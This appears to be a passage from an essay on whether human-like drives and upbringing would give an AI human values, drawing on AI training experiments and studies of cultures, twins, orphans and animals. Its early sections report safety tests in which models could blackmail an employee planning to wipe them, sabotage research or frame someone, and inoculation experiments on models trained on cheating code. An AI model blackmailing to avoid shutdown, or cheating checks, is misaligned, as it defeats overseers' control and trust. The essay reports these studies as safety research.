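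Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closest to holding the training fixed and changing the upbringing. They had models read artificially generated documents about a model spec, which is a statement of how developers want a model to behave, and then trained them further to behave well. Two models given identical further training could end up with different values, depending on which spec they had read about.

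In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. Beforehand, one version had been trained only on ordinary example conversations. The other three had been trained first on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and then on various sets of examples. The better-prepared versions kept their advantage, so the identical rewards didn't erase the effects of the earlier training. But the documents and the rewards encouraged much the same conduct, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had conflicted.

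Another comparison resembles the CoinRun experiment in which 2% of levels were altered. Most of the original reward training consisted of chats in which a user made a harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that were never needed. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on tests in which it had to act on its own.

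### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

Those tests gave the model staged opportunities to misbehave. In one, it read company emails showing that an employee was about to wipe it and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, and the researchers compared several ways of reducing this figure. They mostly trained the model on example responses because this was faster than using rewards, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios.

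| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar temptations, all resisted | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the examples for both the second and third rows, the model always turns down the temptation. To get the better set, the researchers told Claude to think about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote the responses, then removed that instruction before training. If learning only strengthened the act the examples showed, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The difference fits Millidge's view that people rely on concepts of what they should do, although Claude had already learned those concepts from human writing.

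The advice conversations look least like the test, since the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The topic alone didn't produce this result, because misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

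Training on near-copies of a test carries the same danger as always putting the coin at the end. After training on such copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models trained with broader methods. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often carries over poorly to new situations, and that work on Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

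### Bad behaviour that somebody asked for

A child who is rewarded for bluffing well at cards doesn't usually become a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models. The researchers trained a small model on answers to programming problems. Every answer was a cheat that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. A model trained on these answers in the ordinary way learned to cheat. The researchers then kept the answers the same but added an instruction to each problem asking for code that worked only on the visible test.

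When tested without the instruction, the second model cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than it had before seeing any of the answers. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, worked much less well. The method also reduced flattery and abusive language in other models, but small changes in wording could matter. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery, while "respond as if" had much less effect.

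Daniel Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). If the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character, and the model may learn to behave badly only when something in the context prompts it. However, two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

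Both papers trained models to copy answers, not to seek reward, so they show only that the meaning a learner attaches to an act can change what it learns from that act. Researchers disagree about how much this helps when a model is trained to seek reward. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the main cause of bad behaviour in current models is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and neither character training nor inoculation overcomes this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

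## How far do human values differ under similar innate drives?

Human societies provide messier evidence than experiments on AI systems, but the drives involved are much richer. As far as anyone knows, newborns in Pakistan and Australia have, on average, much the same innate drives. If adults in the two countries care about different things, upbringing is the most likely cause.

### Forty years of surveys

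Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people around the world about family, religion, work and morals. By 2022 it had answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Forty questions about values were asked in all seven rounds, and on 27 of them countries' average answers moved further apart. The largest changes were on questions about individual freedom and obedience.

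| Question | Growth in the spread of national averages |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | 42% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, and its change is measured from the earliest round to the latest. Most of the change came from a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it slowed in the later rounds.

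The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the most recent one. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32% to 49%. A gap between the two countries at one time might reflect slightly different innate drives, but neither population's genes can have changed much in forty years. Changes within a country are therefore better evidence for the effect of upbringing.

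It is much harder to say which part of upbringing was responsible. Rich countries tend to share values with other rich countries, but getting richer hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

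The survey records what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they do. A woman who says divorce is never justifiable may still help her sister through one. Survey designers also have little reason to ask about things almost everybody agrees on, so surveys probably make people look more different than they are.

### Splitting money with a stranger

Economists and anthropologists have also studied how people act when their choices cost them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, who can accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

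Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran this game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players didn't know who their partners were, played only once, and divided the local equivalent of at least a day's wages. Offers varied much more between these societies than between groups of university students in industrialised countries, who offer 40% to 45% on average and most often offer half.

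| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered the most, an average of 58%. No society behaved as the selfish model predicts. The researchers ranked the societies by how much their livelihood depended on cooperation outside the family and by how involved they were in markets and larger communities. Together, the rankings accounted for 47% of the variance in average offers between societies, although the researchers couldn't tell which caused which. Age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted very little.

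Procedures differed somewhat from place to place, which could explain some of the variation. But one experimenter, Joseph Henrich, used the same procedure with three groups and got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from Mapuche farmers in Chile and 48% from students in Los Angeles.

Fairly small differences in the company people keep seem to be enough to change how much they share. The Achuar and Quichua who played the ultimatum game lived in the same part of Ecuador, where the two groups often intermarry. Henrich and colleagues paired them at random, so every proposer faced the same risk of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43% of the money and the Quichua 25%. Among the Hadza, people in the largest camp offered 40% and people in the smaller camps 27%, even though families frequently move between camps.

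Even so, a person's society explained only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Some of the rest was probably noise, since each person played once, but people who grew up in the same village clearly differ in generosity. If developers gave an AI the upbringing of a typical Aché child, they still would not know exactly how generous it would become.

The players' reasons varied too. Some of the Au and their neighbours, the Gnau, offered more than half, and responders often turned these offers down. In both societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may call in the debt at an awkward time. An Au villager may therefore see an offer that looks generous to an outsider as an attempt to gain power over her.

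The Aché and the Hadza both share meat widely. Successful Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, so as not to seem boastful. Some Hadza hunters wait outside the camp until dark to sneak their meat home, and Henrich and colleagues attribute Hadza sharing largely to fear of what others would do if they didn't share. If an AI shared for the same reason, its developers might think they had taught it to be generous and learn otherwise only when it could avoid sharing without being caught.

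### Accidents and intentions

Most people in Western countries think it is much worse to poison a well on purpose than by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere agree. They told stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. In the stories, somebody hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag that wasn't theirs, or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the act was an accident or the character had a reason to avoid it.

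Across all the societies, intention made the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. It made them 20 times as high for theft, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. Intention made the most difference in the two Western samples, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. It made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where local norms discourage people from speculating about why others act as they do.

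The study had about 32 people per society, so it could easily have missed a small effect in those two places. One scholar also argues, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, that its theory and methods have many serious weaknesses.

People who give intention little weight may still understand it. In Madagascar, incest is thought to bring catastrophe on innocent people, even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people readily consider intention when they talk about other wrongs, and even when they discuss who is to blame for incest. They argue that incest also raises a more troubling worry about society itself. A later discussion, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, points out that people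 everywhere sometimes judge by actions and results alone. Cultures may therefore differ mainly in how often they do so. An AI could likewise understand the difference between accidental and intentional wrongs and still have learned to treat them alike.

### What nearly every society approves of

Other researchers have looked for agreement. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, predicted that seven kinds of behaviour would count as morally good everywhere, because each solves a common problem of living together:

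- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- reciprocating
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting other people's property

They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements of these seven behaviours, and the judgements they found were uniformly positive. Most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world.

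In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later used software to look for the same seven values in writing about 256 societies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. This study covers many more societies, but it starts from the same seven values, so it doesn't test whether another list would have done as well.

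The categories are also broad. Reciprocity, for example, includes gratitude and making amends but also revenge, so repaying a loan and killing one's brother's murderer both count. Curry and colleagues cite earlier data in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed taking revenge, and in which 38 of 168 societies treated vengeance by the family as a moral duty. Helping one's group includes favouring it over others, and the list doesn't define who belongs to the group or require kindness to strangers. It therefore leaves open most of the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose feelings and interests someone cares about.

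Two societies could also approve of all seven behaviours but disagree about what to do when those behaviours conflict. Curry and colleagues expect people to condemn one of the seven only when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation. That would explain why people disapprove of loyalty among bank robbers, and why they may approve of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. But people often disagree about which form of cooperation is larger, and the employee's boss may think she has betrayed the company.

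Some tendencies that people share even make their values differ. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, a study of five small-scale societies and two large ones, found that people judged a wrong less harshly if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. People who share this tendency but live under different authorities will come to condemn different things. An AI that copied human social motivation, including this tendency, would take some of its morals from whoever it treated as an authority.

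### Twins who grew up in two countries

Surveys and games compare people with different genes, even if the average drives of their societies are similar. Nancy Segal and Yoon-Mi Hur studied two women with the same genes, as Dolan (2022) reports in *Psychologists found a “striking” difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart*. The twins were born in Seoul in 1974. When they were two, one of them got lost while visiting a market with her grandmother. She was taken to a hospital 100 miles away, then placed in foster care, and later adopted by a family in the United States. Her parents searched for her but never found her. She learned that she had a twin after giving a DNA sample in 2018 to a programme that reunites families.

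The two women had very similar personalities. Both were very conscientious and emotionally stable, their self-esteem scores were nearly identical, and both liked their jobs, although one was a government administrator and the other a cook. Their values differed more. The American twin placed more weight on personal autonomy and equality, and her sister on the group and hierarchy, as South Koreans more often do. Their IQs also differed by 16 points, compared with an average of about 7 for identical twins who grow up together, but the American twin had suffered several concussions.

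One pair is too little evidence to conclude that genes set personality and culture sets values. Their families differed as well as their countries. The Korean household was supportive and close, while the American one was strict, religious and full of conflict. Any two people may also differ a little on a questionnaire by chance.

*Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), a larger study of more than 100 sets of twins and triplets separated in infancy, found that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in their social attitudes as those raised together. If social attitudes count as values, this finding seems to conflict with the case of the pair from Seoul. Segal describes that pair as unusual because the two women grew up in different countries. Growing up in different homes within one country may affect people's attitudes much less than growing up in different countries.

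### What heritability measures

Studies of this kind are the main source of estimates of *heritability*. In the simplest case, in which genetic and environmental effects just add together, it is

h² = V(genes) / [V(genes) + V(environment)],

where V(genes) is the variance that genetic differences produce and V(environment) is the variance that differences in upbringing produce. A heritability of 0.8 doesn't mean that genes make up 80% of anybody's character. It is a fact about the differences between people in a particular population.

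Suppose four children grow up in town A and, as adults, rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 100. The town's average is 50. Genes move each person's rating up or down by 2 points, and differences between homes move it up or down by 1. Now suppose the same children grow up instead in town B, where everything from the schools to the songs encourages independence, and each rating is 20 points lower.

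| Effect of genes | Effect of home | Rating in town A | Rating in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 53 | 33 |
| +2 | −1 | 51 | 31 |
| −2 | +1 | 49 | 29 |
| −2 | −1 | 47 | 27 |

In town A, genes contribute 4 to the variance and homes contribute 1, so heritability is 4/5, or 0.8. Heritability is also 0.8 in town B. Yet moving from A to B lowers everybody's rating by 20 points, five times the largest difference that genes make. A researcher who studied only town A would find that homes hardly mattered, and she could not predict the lower ratings in town B.

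If she studied both towns together, with equal numbers in each, the variance from upbringing would be 101 rather than 1, and heritability would fall to 4/105, or about 0.04, even though the genes hadn't changed. So the results from the Minnesota twins and the twins from Seoul don't have to contradict each other.

### Miller's case against shard theory

Geoffrey Miller thinks heritability is a serious problem for shard theory. He cites a review of 2,748 twin studies covering 17,804 traits, mostly behavioural, in which average heritability was 49% and growing up in the same family usually made very little difference. The heritability of political values is about 40%. Researchers have also found genetic influences on religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. Miller argues that genetic differences shouldn't matter this much if values came from experience and a few simple drives that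 everyone shares.

He adds that genetic influence often grows with age. The heritability of intelligence is about 20% in infancy and about 80% in adulthood, and the heritability of prosocial behaviour also rises between the ages of two and seven. Miller would expect genetic influence to shrink with age if genes set up some simple rewards before birth and experience then took over. He also argues that the genome could build something as abstract as a fear of death even if it has no access to that concept in a finished brain. It has no access to a finished spine either, and evolution still produced spines by keeping the genes that built better ones.

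Alex Turner replies that a trait can be heritable without genes specifying it directly. Skill at mathematics is heritable, but there was no evolutionary pressure to develop a mathematics circuit. More plausibly, genes adjust how the brain learns, or how its regions are wired before learning begins, and this happens to help with mathematics.

The earlier example of two communities shows how this could work for a value. Adults approve of sharing 90% of the time in community A and 20% of the time in community B. Suppose Mina's genes make approval worth 1 to her, and Rosa's make it worth 0.5. After long experience in community A, Mina expects a reward of 0.9 from sharing and Rosa expects 0.45. If keeping the biscuit is worth 0.5 to both, Mina shares and Rosa doesn't. Genes explain the whole difference between them, although neither girl has a gene for sharing. In community B they would expect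 0.2 and 0.1, so both would keep their biscuits and there would be no difference in sharing for genes to explain.

So heritable values are compatible with learning from innate rewards, provided the strength of those rewards varies between people. Steven Byrnes's view that the brain unlearns desires its reward function doesn't support could also explain why genetic influence grows with age. A girl who practises the violin to please her parents may give it up once she leaves home, while her sister, who loves the sound, carries on. Neither point shows that the cortex starts blank, and Miller may be right that shard theory leaves out much inherited structure. He expects that an updated version of the theory could accommodate his objection.

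His evidence still matters for anyone who wants to copy human drives. Small genetic differences between people account for a substantial share of the variation in values within a society. An engineer's first attempt at the human reward function would probably be off by much more than the difference between Mina and Rosa.

### What human variation implies for an AI

People with more or less the same drives have come to offer strangers anywhere from a quarter of their money to more than half, and to treat revenge as a crime or a duty. Copying those drives into an AI wouldn't by itself rule out any of these outcomes, since the drives allow at least as wide a range of values as humans have shown. Developers might narrow the range by controlling the AI's upbringing, but they would need to know which features of it mattered. The surveys suggest that even wealth has different effects in different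 places.

The variation among humans doesn't set an upper limit on how far an AI's values could differ from ours. The people in these studies foraged, farmed or worked in offices, and they held different religious beliefs. But nearly all of them had a human body, were raised by other people, learned a language from them, and lived among neighbours about as powerful as they were. Comparing them can't show how values would develop without those shared conditions.

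The seven widely approved behaviours don't limit how far an AI's values could differ from ours either. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a mixture of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. People may respect property partly because of an innate drive, and partly because life in a village is miserable when everyone steals. If village life is the main reason, an AI that never lived in a village might not learn to respect property at all, even if its developers had copied every human drive correctly.

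## What happens when the upbringing or the drives are not human?

Nearly everyone in those surveys and games grew up with somebody who looked after them. Babies in large institutions often don't, though they are presumably born with the same drives as other babies, so they roughly resemble the earlier hypothetical AI with human drives but no human culture. Scientists have also tried the reverse by giving chimpanzees and wolves something like a human upbringing. These animals roughly resemble the hypothetical AI with human company but no social drives.

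### The Bucharest institutions

The best evidence about early deprivation comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* reports that the researchers screened 187 young children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The institutions fed and sheltered them, but each caregiver looked after many children, and no child had a stable caregiver.

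The researchers drew lots to send 68 children to foster families and leave 68 in usual care. Drawing lots matters because adoptive parents may choose healthier or friendlier children, which would make adoption look more beneficial than it is. Romania had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves and encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child. They didn't keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study, and by the age of 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved to families. The trial therefore compares shorter with longer deprivation, and probably understates the effect of a whole childhood in an institution.

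*Attachment* is psychologists' term for a young child's bond with a particular caregiver, whom the child seeks out when frightened or upset. Zeanah (2012), in *Severe Deprivation*, reports that before some children in institutions were randomly assigned to foster care, raters saw a fully developed attachment in only 3% of the institutionalised children, compared with every child in a comparison group living with local families. About 10% of the children in institutions showed no attachment behaviour at all. Foster care reduced the difference between the groups but did not eliminate it.

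| | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of attachment at 3½ years (1 to 9) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Any emotional disorder | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| Any behavioural disorder | 30% | 25% | 7% |

The averages combine different results for girls and boys. McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues found in *Attachment security as a mechanism* that girls in foster care were far more likely to be securely attached than girls in usual care. Boys in foster care scored higher on the nine-point scale than boys in usual care, but the difference in how many were securely attached could have been due to chance.

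Some of the children were too friendly. In one test that Zeanah describes, a stranger comes to the door and tells the child, "Come with me, I have something to show you." A child who goes along finds a researcher they have already met waiting around the corner. Psychiatrists call a strong tendency to approach and follow strangers disinhibited social engagement disorder. In the opposite problem, reactive attachment disorder, a child rarely seeks comfort from anyone. Across nearly 20 years of assessments, foster care reduced symptoms of disinhibited social engagement disorder by 0.35 standard deviations and symptoms of reactive attachment disorder by 0.61, according to caregivers' reports. The over-friendly children evidently still wanted human company, but they seem to have lacked a preference for particular people, which children normally acquire from being with the same few adults every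 day.

The children's relationships with their peers recovered less clearly. When Zeanah's team watched pairs of eight-year-olds build with Lego and play other games, those from the usual-care group were more awkward and aggressive. But by age 12, teachers and caregivers saw no difference in peer relationships between the foster-care and usual-care groups, and both did worse than children who had never lived in an institution.

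### Callousness and the response to reward

None of these results is a direct measure of values. The project came closest with a study of callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings, which in childhood can precede psychopathy. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the children at age 12, along with 50 who had never been in an institution. The children with a history of institutional care had higher levels of these traits. Among the boys, the foster-care group had lower levels than the usual-care group.

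The benefit to boys seemed to come from caregivers responding when the child was distressed. Caregivers' warmth didn't account for it. This is a statistical finding from one subgroup of a fairly small trial, so it needs to be replicated. Girls had the largest gains in attachment, so secure attachment is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the boys' benefit.

The study complicates Steven Byrnes's suggestion that sociopaths have weak innate social rewards, though he may be right about many of them. Boys were assigned by lot, regardless of their genes, either to a family or back to the institution, and those sent back were likely to end up more callous. If an AI with human drives turned out callous, its developers couldn't assume that they had copied the drives badly.

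Deprivation may also have changed how the children responded to reward. In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018), 12-year-olds played a game in which they could win 0, 1, 2 or 4 stars by responding quickly and accurately to a piñata. When more stars were on offer, accuracy rose about as much in the foster-care group as in children who had never lived in an institution, but it rose less in the usual-care group. The usual-care group was also worse at learning a repeating pattern in a sequence of numbers, so the problem may lie in learning more generally and not only in how rewarding they found the stars.

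Sheridan and colleagues suggest that caregivers provide most of a baby's early rewards, and that a baby whose cries go unanswered has little chance to learn that its actions have any effect. In the earlier example of two communities, upbringing changed what a child expected from sharing but did not change her reward function or learning rate. The Romanian children's upbringing may have changed one or both. An AI whose reward function stayed fixed in code would differ from people here, because its upbringing could not change that function.

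*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) is the latest report on the survivors' everyday abilities. It describes an analysis of 93 of the original 136 participants at nearly 19. In skills such as communication, self-care and getting on with people, the foster-care group functioned on average like 15-year-olds and the usual-care group like children of twelve and a half. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution. A later follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026), covers only physical health.

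### Sensitive periods

A *sensitive period* is a stage of development when experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. Learning afterwards is still possible, but it takes more effort and may never be complete. In a *critical period*, missing the experience does permanent damage. In *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) give ducklings as a likely example of a critical period. A newly hatched duckling follows whatever moves in front of it, and if nothing moves in front of it in time, it never learns to follow anything. They think human attachment has a sensitive period instead.

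The update rule roughly illustrates the difference between a sensitive period and a critical one. Suppose a child's learning rate, α, is 0.1 when she is small and later drops to 0.01. In community A, where adults approve of sharing 90% of the time, the young child expects a reward of 0.79 after sharing 20 times. A child who arrives after the drop expects only 0.16 after sharing 20 times, and needs to share about 210 times to reach 0.79. The time before the drop would be a sensitive period. If α fell to zero instead, approval would teach the later child nothing, and the period would be critical.

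In Bucharest, 69% of the children who joined a foster family before the age of two were securely attached at three and a half, compared with 29% of those who joined one later. Nelson and colleagues put the cut-off at 12 months for repetitive movements such as rocking, 15 months for language, 20 months for teacher-rated social skills, and 24 months for attachment. They found no clear cut-off for competence with peers, so the figure for social skills is shakier than the others. In a study of 165 Romanian children adopted by British families, almost all of those with lasting problems typical of deprivation had been older than six months at adoption.

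These ages are less certain than the benefit of foster care itself. The researchers randomly chose which children went to a family, but not how old each child was at the time. Children who moved later had also spent longer in the institution, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that the timing of deprivation is hard to separate from its length. Some of the advantage of early placement also faded. In *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, 79% of children placed before 20 months were doing well at age 12, compared with 46% of those placed later. But in the pooled analysis of IQ, growth, brain activity and psychiatric symptoms, the age of placement no longer made a detectable difference by age 16. By then it mattered more whether a child had stayed with the same foster family. All the foster children had joined their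 first foster family by 33 months, so the trial can't show whether a family would help as much at age ten.

The duckling is a simple case of symbol grounding. Its genes don't need to describe its mother, because in nature the first large thing that moves near a hatchling is nearly always her. The duckling has a drive to follow something, and what it follows depends on what is nearby when the drive takes hold. If human bonds depend even partly on a similar arrangement, engineers who copied the drive would also have to copy its timing and make sure the right people were present. Otherwise, the AI might become attached to whatever it spent that period with, such as a test program.

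### Feral children

Children who grew up alone or among animals would have human drives with hardly any human upbringing, but most stories about them are unreliable. The best-known case of children supposedly raised by wolves, that of Amala and Kamala in 1920s Bengal, rests on the word of the clergyman who ran their orphanage. The French surgeon Serge Aroles searched the archives for every known report between 1304 and 1954 and concluded that only one was authentic, that of Marie-Angélique Le Blanc, who lived in the forests of France for ten years and later learned to read and write. She was nine when she went into the forest, so she had already spent most of her childhood among people.

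Victor of Aveyron certainly existed. Villagers caught him in 1800, when he was about twelve, and a physician spent five years trying to teach him to speak. But nobody knows what Victor was like before he was alone, or why he was alone. His parents may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. The Bucharest researchers could rule out that kind of explanation because they assigned children to groups at random, by drawing slips of paper from a hat.

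### Apes and wolves in human company

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months as a sister to their baby son Donald. Gua never learned to talk. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, as a human child and gave her speech therapy, which included moving her jaw with their hands. Viki learned to say four words: "mama", "papa", "up" and "cup".

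A loving human home didn't turn either chimpanzee into a human child. But later chimpanzees did much better with sign language than Viki did with speech, so part of her difficulty was that her vocal tract was unsuited to speech. That makes her trouble with speech poor evidence about her drives. The families were also more interested in language and skills than in what the chimpanzees cared about.

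Wolves and dogs make a closer comparison, because they are near relatives with similar bodies. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, researchers raised 16 wolf pups and 11 dog pups by hand and tested them repeatedly between the ages of 3 and 24 weeks. The tests included fetching, coming when called, sitting on command and putting up with being brushed. The wolves remained harder to handle, especially when they wanted something. Another 12 dogs, raised by their own mothers, did about as well at fetching and coming when called as the hand-raised dogs, so intensive human care made little difference to the dogs. It also didn't make the wolves behave like dogs.

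Upbringing still has a large effect on wolves. Hand-reared wolves lose much of their fear of people, become socially attracted to them and can follow a pointing finger, according to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*. In pointing tests by Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), described in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact and struggled more with the person holding them, and wolf pups also bit that person more. Dogs also look at people more than wolves do, even when the wolves have had far more human contact, perhaps because wolves keep working at a problem for longer before giving up.

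Lazzaroni, Range and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction*, conclude from studies like these that domestication changed dogs' general attitude to people more than it gave them special social skills. Domestication doesn't seem to have made dogs kinder. In *Wolves, but not dogs, are prosocial in a touch screen task*, nine hand-raised wolves were more willing than six similarly raised dogs to benefit a member of their own pack. These samples are small, and the wolves in such studies are often related. Still, the result suggests that a strongly cooperative animal may save its cooperation for its own kind. An AI with copied social drives might likewise direct them mainly at other AIs.

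The wolves fit the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that upbringing works only on responses the learner already has. That argument is a problem for any plan to raise an AI in a family without first giving it suitable drives.

### Breeding foxes for friendliness

Wolves and dogs separated at least 15,000 years ago, and much besides their drives may have changed since. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment that partly avoids this problem. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and that only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation bred. The experimenters picked foxes that whined and wagged their tails when a person approached.

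Most of the original foxes were afraid of people, aggressive towards them, or both. *Human Social Evolution* recounts that the selected foxes were eager for human contact within several generations. They also had a less active hormonal stress system, which the hypothalamus helps to control. This fits Byrnes's claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate drives, but it doesn't show that the foxes' rewards changed. A less fearful fox would approach people more often, and could then learn that they were pleasant company.

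The foxes lived under controlled conditions, so differences in upbringing probably don't explain the change. The speed of the change is less impressive because farmers had already bred the founding foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. Some of those ancestors came from Canadian farms that had selected foxes that could breed in captivity.

Belyaev changed the foxes' response to people without understanding the circuits behind it. AI developers could do something similar by making many versions of a reward function and keeping those that produced friendly systems. The foxes suggest two reasons for caution. First, their ears, tails, coats and breeding seasons are said to have changed along with their temperament, though *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a general set of such changes problematic. Second, a fox's tail-wagging shows that it wants people's company, not that it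 cares what happens to them. An AI selected for friendly behaviour might likewise acquire only a desire for people's company.

### What carries over to an AI

The children show that human drives don't reliably produce ordinary human bonds without ordinary human care, although 23% of the usual-care group were doing well at 12. Hand-reared wolves accept people as companions, but human care doesn't make up for the drives they lack.

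The case for upbringing is weaker for an AI, because deprivation harms a child's brain in general ways. Nelson and colleagues cite studies that found less grey and white matter and weaker electrical activity in children from institutions. In the Bucharest trial, foster care raised IQ and improved attachment. Some of the children's social difficulties may therefore have come from a general difficulty with learning, which an AI that never had a caregiver need not share. Developers could give it all the conversation and stimulation it could use. They could also keep its learning rate high or restart from an earlier copy.

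But even these children had human bodies, language and company, so their childhoods were much closer to ordinary than an AI's would be. The researchers were also looking for known disorders and delays, so they might not have noticed if a child had come to care about something strange that didn't fit any of them.

The animal experiments don't isolate the effect of innate drives, because a wolf differs from a dog, and a chimpanzee from a child, in how fast it grows up and what it can learn, as well as in what it finds rewarding. Engineers could isolate that effect by training two AIs with the same learning algorithm and the same experiences but different social drives. If an AI turned out callous, such a comparison could show whether a missing drive was the cause.

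## Do people with atypical bodies develop ordinary moral values?

Some people are born unable to feel pain, move their face, see, or hear. Most of them presumably have ordinary innate drives, because their conditions usually affect the nerves, eyes or ears rather than the circuits that produce rewards. They differ from other people mainly in the information that reaches those drives. An AI with copied human drives but no human body would lack much of the same information.

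Researchers have rarely asked people with atypical bodies what they think is right or wrong. They have mostly tested abilities that people use in moral life, such as noticing that someone is hurt or mistaken. A person can have these abilities without caring about anyone, as Byrnes believes is true of sociopaths. Normal results are therefore only indirect evidence of ordinary values.

### People who have never felt pain

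A popular theory holds that people empathise with pain by simulating it, so when you see a friend burn her hand, your brain partly replays what a burn feels like. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have no experience of pain to replay. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared people with this condition to a group with normal sensation. According to the blog post *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), none of the 12 patients flinched at strong pressure or at temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

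| Task | Patients compared with other people |
|---|---|
| Rate the pain of described events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference |
| Judge pain from facial expressions | Very similar |
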